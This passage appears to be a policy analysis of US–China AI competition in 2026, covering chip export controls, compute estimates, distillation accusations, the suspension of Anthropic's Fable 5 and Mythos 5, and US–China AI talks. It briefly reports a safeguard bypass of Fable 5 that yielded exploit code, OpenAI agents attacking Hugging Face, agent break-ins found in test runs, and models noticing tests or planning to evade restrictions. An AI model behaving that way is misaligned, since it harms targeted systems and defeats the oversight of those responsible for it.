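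Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The public can comment until 19 January, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers delayed or cancelled after the rule came out.

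The legal basis for restricting remote access is open to challenge. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity wasn't subject to its export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported a bill giving it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. BIS now maintains that much of this business has been illegal since 2023, and tells companies to report their own violations. A data-centre operator that relied on the earlier advice would have a decent argument in court.

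### How much computing power Chinese developers have

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, runs a data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, based on satellite images of its rooftop cooling equipment and figures on Huawei's chip sales. Cottier and Bye (2026) found in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that the site is one of the largest AI data centres in China but has only about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

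Electricity isn't the main problem for Chinese developers. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing with the same power, so a Chinese site with as much power as an American one would have only about 40% of its computing capacity. Epoch estimates that the campus uses 286 megawatts, including a building not yet in use. That figure lies between the capacity of the campus's backup generators (230 megawatts) and that of its substation (304 megawatts), so a very large error is unlikely. The number of chips inside is harder to check.

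A figure for the whole country is harder to get. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* hopes that the US government secretly has a credible estimate, and argues that Washington needs something like a know-your-customer scheme to enforce its chip rules and learn how companies get around them. Measured in H100s, the rental threshold, the H200 licences and the two sites compare like this:

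| | Computing power in H100s |
|---|---|
| Remote-access threshold | 758 |
| Horinger, August 2026 | 81,000 |
| Horinger, projected for early 2028 | 141,000 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | about 600,000 |
| H200-class chips approved by May 2026 | about 880,000 |
| Colossus 2, implied by the 7% figure | about 1.2 million |

Each H200 counts as one H100 here because the two chips have the same peak speed. By that measure, the chips held in Hong Kong had more than seven times the computing power of Horinger.

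On paper, even Horinger could train a model as large as the biggest Chinese ones in about a week, at the same 40% of peak throughput. Huawei's chips would probably do worse in practice, but even at 10% the run would take only a month. A shortage of chips for the final training run therefore can't fully explain the Chinese lag.

But besides the final run, a developer needs chips to test ideas on smaller models, run reinforcement learning and serve customers. Horinger also has many users other than AI developers. Moonshot had to stop accepting subscriptions three days after launching K3 because it lacked computing power. A developer with fewer chips runs fewer experiments, and this probably matters more than how long the final run takes.

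Huawei can't soon fill the gap left by US controls. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia and is unlikely to catch up by 2030. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need in large amounts. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's entire usable supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

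The software for Chinese chips is also worse. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes it as unstable, buggy and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. They do some training on domestic chips. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on a domestic cluster of 50,000 chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim.

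Rented chips have therefore been important. In October, before the new rule, the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated that overseas data centres could supply about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on an earnings call that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the timing of Tencent's next models. Executives don't usually volunteer bad news on these calls, so his statement is good evidence that the rule hurts Chinese developers.

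Smuggling makes up for some of the shortage. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, almost nine times the power that Horinger uses for its AI computers. In December 2025 the House Select Committee on China (2025) alleged that DeepSeek depended on smuggled chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the weights of Chinese open models, suggesting that developers had trained them on Blackwell chips. The US has never allowed Nvidia to sell those chips to China. Such patterns can show which kind of chip a developer used but not where it was, so they don't distinguish smuggled chips from chips rented abroad.

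### Does a US lead buy time for safety?

When BIS announced the remote-access rule, it said it wanted to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Johnson sees growing concern about AI-assisted hacking and bioweapons as a motive for the rule. The argument that slowing Chinese developers would give American ones time to work on safety comes mostly from outside the government.

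Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that democracies should slow AI development enough to handle its dangers. But he warns that if they slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them. He wants to keep the lead as large as possible because a larger lead allows a longer slowdown. With a lead of four months, the average that Epoch AI has measured since January, American developers could stop for about four months before Chinese ones caught up. This assumes that Chinese developers would keep the same pace without new American models to learn from, which is doubtful.

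UK AISI measured a lead of four to seven months in hacking skills, which also gives defenders that much time to prepare. The lead is therefore real and somewhat useful, whatever caused it.

It is less clear how much of the US lead comes from chip controls. The House committee called the controls "highly effective in securing the U.S. lead", but US companies started earlier and had more money, so they would be expected to lead anyway. Measuring the effect of the controls would require estimating how far behind DeepSeek or Alibaba would be if they could buy any chip they wanted. The figures above show only that Chinese companies have much less computing power, and that the controls are part of the reason, along with Beijing's own import limits.

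It's also uncertain whether American companies would spend the extra time on safety. The training delays that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted in November are slight evidence that they might. Neither delay is longer than the current lead, and it isn't known whether the lead influenced either decision.

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that any lead over China will seem large enough for the US to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian writes that several people in Washington said stricter export controls would make the US more comfortable with slowing down, but none had a clear answer when asked how large a lead would be enough. Qian worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI. People who want a larger lead also want to advance American AI, including with AI that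 improves itself, which is one of the things a slowdown is supposed to restrain.

This is a strong objection to the way people use the argument, though not to the argument itself. Amodei could answer it by saying how large a lead Anthropic would need to support a slowdown of a given length. Without such a figure, nobody can check whether the controls have gained enough time, or whether anyone is using that time.

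The other argument for controls is based on how Chinese developers behave. When DeepSeek released V3.2 without mentioning any safety tests, Shakeel Hashim wrote in Transformer that this strengthened the case for chip controls, because the US should try to hold back China's AI development if China can't be trusted to act responsibly. He thought it also strengthened the argument for American companies to race and cut corners, since dangerous models would exist anyway, and made international agreements more urgent. The argument for controls depends on Chinese developers remaining careless, and it has weakened somewhat since then. DeepSeek now has a release policy, and Moonshot and Tencent have limited their models' hacking skills.

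Chip controls are also poorly targeted at this problem. They slow down all Chinese developers, careful or not, and don't reward testing. Most of the AI agents behind the Vapor Panda attacks ran on models from DeepSeek, which reportedly trained them in China and so lost little when the US restricted rented chips. Attackers also tend to choose cheap models, which would remain available even if controls succeeded in limiting the largest training runs. With more chips, however, DeepSeek might have built a better model that the same attackers could have used.

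BIS could link the two aims more directly through licensing. It already reviews applications case by case, and could approve more chips for developers that test their models before releasing weights. It would need a way to check the tests, which would be hard without the developers' cooperation. But the policy would at least give Chinese developers a reason to want foreign testers to examine their models.

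### What the controls might cost

Critics claim that the controls push Chinese companies towards open and efficient models by making chips scarce, leave them less computing power for safety work, and destroy trust.

Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* supports the first claim, linking the shortage of chips to more efficient training, cheaper models and the boom in open releases. The link to open releases is plausible because a developer without enough chips to serve its customers can publish the weights and let other companies run the model on their own chips. Moonshot's trouble with K3 subscriptions fits this explanation. The new rule could add to the pressure to publish weights, because a Chinese company that can't rent chips abroad could still reach foreign customers through an American cloud provider that downloads its weights.

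Alibaba's behaviour also fits the idea that a shortage of chips encourages openness, since it has its own cloud business and more chips than the start-ups, and it keeps its best model closed. But start-ups also publish weights to become known, and Meta released Llama's weights without any shortage of chips. Alibaba also kept Qwen4-Max closed in the same week that the US cut off much of its rented computing capacity. Hugging Face asserts the link between scarcity and openness but doesn't measure it, and the companies' choices so far don't settle whether it exists.

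Efficiency may be the more important half of this claim. In UK AISI's simulated network attack, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about one-seventieth as much to run as Claude Opus. If US controls forced DeepSeek to make its models this cheap, they may have helped attackers as well as legitimate users such as hospitals. However, every developer wants lower running costs, and Chinese companies compete fiercely on price, so DeepSeek might have made its models just as cheap even with a million H200s.

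The claim about safety work is weakest when it comes to testing. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. UK AISI and CAISI gave K3 ten attempts at the simulated network, with up to 100 million tokens each. With 104 billion active parameters, that comes to at most

2 × 1.04 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹ ≈ 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP,

about a hundred-thousandth of a 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP training run. A company that can train K3 can afford that. A full set of tests would cost more, but even a hundred tests of this size would use only a thousandth of the training compute.

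Other safety work needs more computing power. Moonshot's comparison of K3.1 Pro with an unfiltered version took additional training, and so did OpenAI's deliberately corrupted version of gpt-oss. When chips are scarce, a team that wants to run such experiments has to compete for them with teams working on the next product. No Chinese company has published how it divides its chips between safety research and product development, so it isn't possible to say whether the controls have reduced safety research. The controls could hardly have caused the lack of published results, because publishing a test a company has already run takes no chips.

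The claim about trust is the hardest to measure. *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the remote-access rule by promising unspecified countermeasures. Chinese officials may well be reluctant to discuss the dangers of AI with a government that openly tries to hold back China's AI industry. They could see proposed safety limits as another way to keep China behind, and Amodei's argument that slowing down requires a lead over China would not reassure them.

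Yet cooperation has not collapsed. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in the week the rule took effect, and DeepSeek published its release policy two weeks later. Negotiators have also kept chips off the agenda of the two countries' AI talks. Still, the two sides might have agreed on more without the controls.

Loosening the controls doesn't necessarily create goodwill. When Washington allowed H200 sales in January 2026, Beijing kept most of the chips out to protect its own chip industry. Chinese leaders seem to want independence from American chips whether or not the US will sell them, so relaxing the controls in return for safety commitments might be worth less to Beijing than American negotiators expect. It would be worth more to companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which had permission to buy 225,000 H200s between them.

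## Distillation and the closing of US models to China

A Chinese developer that can't get enough chips can save computing power by training its model on a stronger model's answers. US officials and companies accuse Chinese developers of doing this without permission to American models on an enormous scale. American companies have responded by hiding more of what their models produce and checking customers more strictly. For two and a half weeks in June 2026, the US government also barred all foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, though the reported reasons concerned hacking and military use more than copying.

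### The accusations

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they wrote that the companies had extracted "billions of tokens" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' AI development.

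The agencies were more specific than earlier accusers. They listed which American models each company had used and for which skills, but some of the details are inconsistent. They say DeepSeek used twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The twelve include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, long after R1. DeepSeek could have used them for a later version of V3, but not in the period the agencies give.

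The agencies also say Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was on sale for only about 18 days before K3's launch on 16 July. In *How distillation is used today*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, responds to a similar claim by a technology columnist. He thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 as a teacher model. Moonshot's list even includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away.

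These may be drafting errors, and they don't show that the main accusation is false. The claim about the Chinese government is harder to assess because the agencies' summary gives no evidence for it. Even if officials knew about the campaigns, they may not have ordered or supported them. The agencies also infer from the scale and sophistication of the distillation that it is the companies' core method, but the amount a company copied doesn't show how much its model learned from it.

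Anthropic had published more concrete evidence in February, when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, it accused Alibaba of a larger campaign that used almost 25,000 accounts in six weeks, according to iTnews (*Anthropic alleges Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026).

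| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that would pass Chinese censorship |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Reasoning by agents, software engineering, long tasks |

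Anthropic said it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's logs, and Anthropic competes with all four companies. But it says other companies saw the same actors on their platforms, and OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns.

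Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. According to Anthropic and the US agencies, the developers got access through resellers, cloud platforms and shared subscriptions that hid who the customer was.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the agencies' accusation baseless the next day. Its statement, translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), described distillation as a neutral method that companies use everywhere, including in the US. The ministry objected to the regional restrictions in American user agreements and threatened countermeasures if the US used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. It didn't address the alleged fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately comment, according to Broadband Breakfast's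 *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

The ministry also accused the US of double standards, since American companies distil Chinese models. At least one has done so. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, an American developer, used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its own model. However, the dispute is mostly about permission, because Moonshot publishes Kimi for others to use, whereas Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to train a competitor.

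Anthropic's own record makes its complaint look less principled. Music publishers are suing it for copying song lyrics without a licence to train Claude, and Anthropic argues that the copying is fair use (Music Business Worldwide, *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*, 2026).

### Which abilities and safeguards carry over

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Washington security think tank CNAS, describes four ways a developer can use a stronger model to train its own: generating new training examples, writing out reasoning step by step, cleaning existing data, and grading the new model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Lambert thinks the examples matter most, especially when a developer is starting in a field where its model is weak. Grading with a model as expensive as Fable 5 would cost too much for the little it would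 add.

A distilled model learns whatever is in its training examples, including unwanted habits. Lambert says this is why some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude. Refusals could also carry over if the developer left them in the training data, but a developer that wants useful answers has good reason to remove them. The filters around Claude, which are separate from the model, can't carry over.

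The safety concern about distillation is reasonable. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from an industry body of American developers, warns that a company can copy a model's abilities without its protections. In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios went further, writing that distillation lets foreign developers "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models, as Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reported. "Strip" is misleading, because the copied answers never contained most of those protections. The Chinese developer has to build its own, as it would for a model trained without distillation. Moonshot, for example, has been accused of distilling Claude, but it later removed hacking material from the training data for K3.1 Pro.

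Filters on an American model can also keep some of its abilities from passing to a model distilled from it. The Decoder gives this as the reason Kimi K3 was so much weaker at cyberattacks than at general tasks. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced attacks, so a training set built from Claude's answers would contain plenty of ordinary programming but few working exploits. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with those filters off, so they measured abilities that a distiller could hardly have copied.

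This explanation is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if Moonshot had spent its limited computing power on skills that customers pay for. CNAS makes the same point about Chinese models in general and says nobody can tell the two causes apart without access to the developers' data. If Fable 5 came too late to influence K3, the first explanation also requires that the filters on older Claude models blocked the same requests.

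Even if The Decoder is right, the protection doesn't last long. A developer can copy general programming ability from an American model and add the hacking skills through its own training, the way Z.ai taught GLM-5.3 to find software flaws.

### How much of Chinese progress it explains

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the best independent estimate of how much computing power distillation saves. It tentatively concludes that the saving is several-fold but probably not tenfold, so distillation probably could not make up for having a tenth of a competitor's computing power.

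DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller Qwen models. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 94.3% on a mathematics test, against R1's 97.3%, and 62.1% on hard science questions, against 71.5%. The 1.5-billion-parameter version scored only 33.8% on the science questions. Distillation saved far more computing power in mathematics than in science, so an estimate of the savings based on one subject could be badly wrong. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may do well on popular tests but worse at other tasks.

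Lambert used Anthropic's February figures to estimate how much text the companies had obtained, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax together got

16.4 million × 10,000 to 25,000 ≈ 160 to 410 billion tokens.

That is only about 1% of the tens of trillions of tokens used to train a large model, but it is a lot for fine-tuning. Lambert's team used about 20 billion tokens for that stage of the open model Olmo 3. Lambert considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. That may be slightly too dismissive, since the same calculation gives 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, and Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion were enough to distil R1. Still, so small a figure is hard to reconcile with the agencies' claim that distillation is central to DeepSeek's work, unless DeepSeek took much more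 from other American models or some of its distillation went undetected.

Distillation may also matter less over time because developers now devote more of their training to reinforcement learning, where another model's answers can't replace the model's own attempts. Lambert concludes that distillation helps Chinese developers but isn't a crucial factor, and adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) also argues that Chinese progress would not slow much without distillation. In testimony to the House committee on China, Chan pointed to the original research that Chinese laboratories publish.

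CNAS, a think tank, thinks the effect is larger, arguing that it would be a "remarkable strategic error" for companies in such a competitive market to spend so much on distillation if it didn't work. It also quotes Wang Xiang, a Fudan University researcher, who said that Chinese AI companies must stop relying on shortcuts. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* (2026) found Chinese papers on distilling reasoning from frontier models, many written by researchers linked to the military or the defence industry.

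This shows that Chinese developers and researchers find distillation useful, which nobody seriously disputes. Measuring how useful it is would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders don't have the data.

On this evidence, the agencies' word "core" is too strong. But a several-fold saving is very valuable to a company short of chips, and it weakens the effect of US chip controls. Stopping distillation would probably widen the American lead somewhat. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent start-ups more than ByteDance or Xiaomi, which have plenty of their own data.

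### Hidden reasoning and altered answers

US law so far gives companies little help against distillation, so most of the defence has been left to them. Osmonbekov (2026) noted in Fortune that export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale. Shepard (2026) reported in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* that a bill to punish it passed a House committee in April and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of sanctions in July.

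Many American developers now hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially good training material. Google used to show Gemini's reasoning, and some well-known early research on reasoning models relied on it. Lambert thinks Google stopped showing it probably for fear of distillation. This makes safety work harder because a model's reasoning can reveal that it has noticed a test or is planning to get around a restriction, which an outside researcher who sees only the final answer may miss. People who run an open-weight Chinese model themselves can read all of its written reasoning, so the Chinese models are easier to study in this respect.

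The US agencies also advised companies to "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful as training data. Anthropic says it is developing countermeasures of this kind that won't make Claude worse for legitimate customers.

Safety researchers can be hard to distinguish from distillers. Anthropic looks for large numbers of very similar prompts aimed at a narrow set of abilities, and automated red-teaming produces the same pattern. Anthropic can often tell the difference because most researchers don't spread their requests over hundreds of accounts. But if a company mistakes a researcher for a distiller and secretly degrades the answers, the researcher will unknowingly publish false results. An open refusal would do less damage. Companies could also register outside evaluators and promise them unaltered answers, though the evaluators would then have to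 identify themselves to the company they are testing.

Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts and security research programmes because distillers often used these routes to gain access. An established university can probably pass the checks, but an independent researcher may find it harder. Researchers in China are worse off. Fudan's group in Shanghai, for example, compares American and Chinese models but can't simply buy access to Claude. A Fudan memo on the dispute (Fudan University, 2026) suggests that the US wants to keep access to frontier AI aligned with its own interests.

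Catching distillers can also conflict with customers' privacy. If a company spreads its requests over several providers, each provider sees only part of the distillation campaign. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation attempts, but CNAS notes that Amazon promises cloud customers not to pass their prompts and answers to the models' developers.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

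Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

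The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check customers' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government cited national security. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. A Reuters report carried by iTnews describes a broader fear among officials that military intelligence services in China and elsewhere could use the models. Neither account mentions distillation as a reason for the order, although Anthropic had sent its letter about Alibaba only two days earlier.

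The method came from Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that much weaker models could do the same, including Kimi K2.7, an older Moonshot model. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but if its tests are right, the order kept foreigners from using an American model for something a Chinese model could already do.

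On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the Amazon method more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to new models for testing. OpenAI had also been asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

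Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law with clear procedures. A rule based on nationality is also poorly suited to safety testing. The British AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but the order as worded barred the institute's British staff as well as Chinese intelligence officers. The order was also stricter in one respect than China's draft export controls, which would let foreigners keep using Chinese models as long as the weights stay in China.

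The suspension was too short to show whether cutting off access slows Chinese developers. Moonshot launched K3 two weeks after it ended.

### Restricted findings in cryptography

By December, American companies were withholding research results as well as models. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the US government about weaknesses their AI systems had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers, messages and software updates. The NSA asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's summary of a New York Times report, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

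In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and they maintain that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

There is a good case for some secrecy. Replacing a widely used encryption method takes years, and publishing an attack before a replacement is ready would help criminals and spies. But the NSA breaks foreign codes and also protects American ones, so other countries may suspect that it wants to use the weaknesses first. Foreign researchers have the same worry about the Chinese databases that collect unpublished software flaws.

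The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser agrees that disclosure needs care but opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argues that no one can assume discoveries of such weaknesses will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Blocking distillation wouldn't contain them either, because a Chinese laboratory with a good enough model could find the same weaknesses without seeing the American results. Secrecy therefore gives defenders a head start of unknown length, which helps only if the people who maintain the affected systems, including those outside the United States, learn enough to begin replacing them.

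## US–China talks and international AI safety bodies

In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The written agreement is only a few sentences long. Most of the detail comes from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's interviews and speeches, and Chinese officials have confirmed only part of it.

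### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both called the meeting "constructive", according to Xu and Yang (2024) in *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation*. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, treated the talks as a way to manage security risks, while China saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as earlier climate talks had done.

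In November 2024 President Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima. The two agreed that humans must stay in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. An official Chinese summary made the same point. KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) noted that China had never said this before. Xi also criticised American export controls at the meeting.

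The Lima agreement is narrow, and neither country can check whether the other keeps it. But both governments put it in writing in nearly the same terms, which they have not done for any later promise about military AI.

Official talks on AI then stopped for more than two years. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) called the gap remarkable given how fast the technology had advanced.

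### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

President Trump visited Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026. Four days later, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Guo described the two countries as leading AI powers that needed to work together. Bessent, by contrast, said that month that the US would put its own best practices and values into the rules and "roll those out to the world", and that he doubted there would be any talks if China were ahead (The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

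Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also run the two countries' trade negotiations, met in New York on 20 September. They talked for 12 hours, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the US had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Xinhua, China's state news agency, said only that the two had discussed issues "relating to AI", as ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) noted.

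The next day Bessent added that the two sides wanted to agree on the main dangers, and named uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers as candidates (*US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*). China's Ministry of Commerce later confirmed that He and Bessent would lead the dialogue and had already held its first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, but it did not repeat Bessent's list of dangers.

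Xi then made a state visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September. Each government published its own version of the outcome, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. They match on the main points:

- The two countries set up a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI.
- They agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents.
- They planned another exchange, "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

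The most visible difference is the name of the technology. The White House calls it "super intelligence", or SI, and says both leaders agreed to use the term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's text still uses "AI". Its Foreign Ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported, which does not amount to agreement.

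The vocabulary probably won't cause harm if both governments mean the same systems. Neither text defines an incident, which matters more. Bessent's proposal was limited to threats to national security, and neither version includes that limit.

Trump was also reluctant to share, saying that the US was not "putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead doesn't "open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

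### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest official description of the talks. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of the technology. This goes well beyond the September texts, which mention only an exchange of views. He also repeated that each side would be able to alert the other directly to serious incidents.

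Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Chinese account doesn't mention the incident channel, an exchange of testing methods or military AI.

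The next day Bessent announced an agreement on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

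Bessent also gave two versions of it in the same interview, one covering "any military decisions" and the other only "major" operations. A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would break the first but might be allowed under the second. Both armed forces have reasons to prefer the looser version. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to decide faster than its enemies. Liao adds that commanders under pressure may follow the machine's recommendation, so even a rule requiring human involvement may achieve little unless it specifies what the human must do.

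*Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails". He has not said what the guardrails are. He also said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though at the summit in Shenzhen he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation". These positions are compatible if he accepts a deal with China but rejects rules that many countries write together.

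In the CNBC interview, Bessent wrongly claimed that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and Bessent himself had said in September that OpenAI's management was responsible. If American officials expect danger only from Chinese models, they will have trouble designing a channel that must also carry warnings about American ones.

It is unclear whether the dialogue session planned for November took place, as neither government appears to have announced one by 5 December. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the leaders' hour-long conversation may have been the only talks held. They also had to discuss trade, Taiwan and Iran, which left little time for testing methods.

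### What the incident channel has to define

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge proposes that the governments notify each other when an agent gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

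Triolo's trigger would bring earlier warnings, because an agent usually has to break in before it can do damage. It probably wouldn't send many false alarms through the channel, since Anthropic's review of its past test runs found only three break-ins. But a government would have to admit to a larger number of embarrassing mistakes, including harmless ones that nobody else had noticed.

The two governments could use the channel to report accidents much more easily than deliberate attacks, since neither will tell the other about its own spies' hacking. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate use of AI as a weapon, and thinks that anything affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

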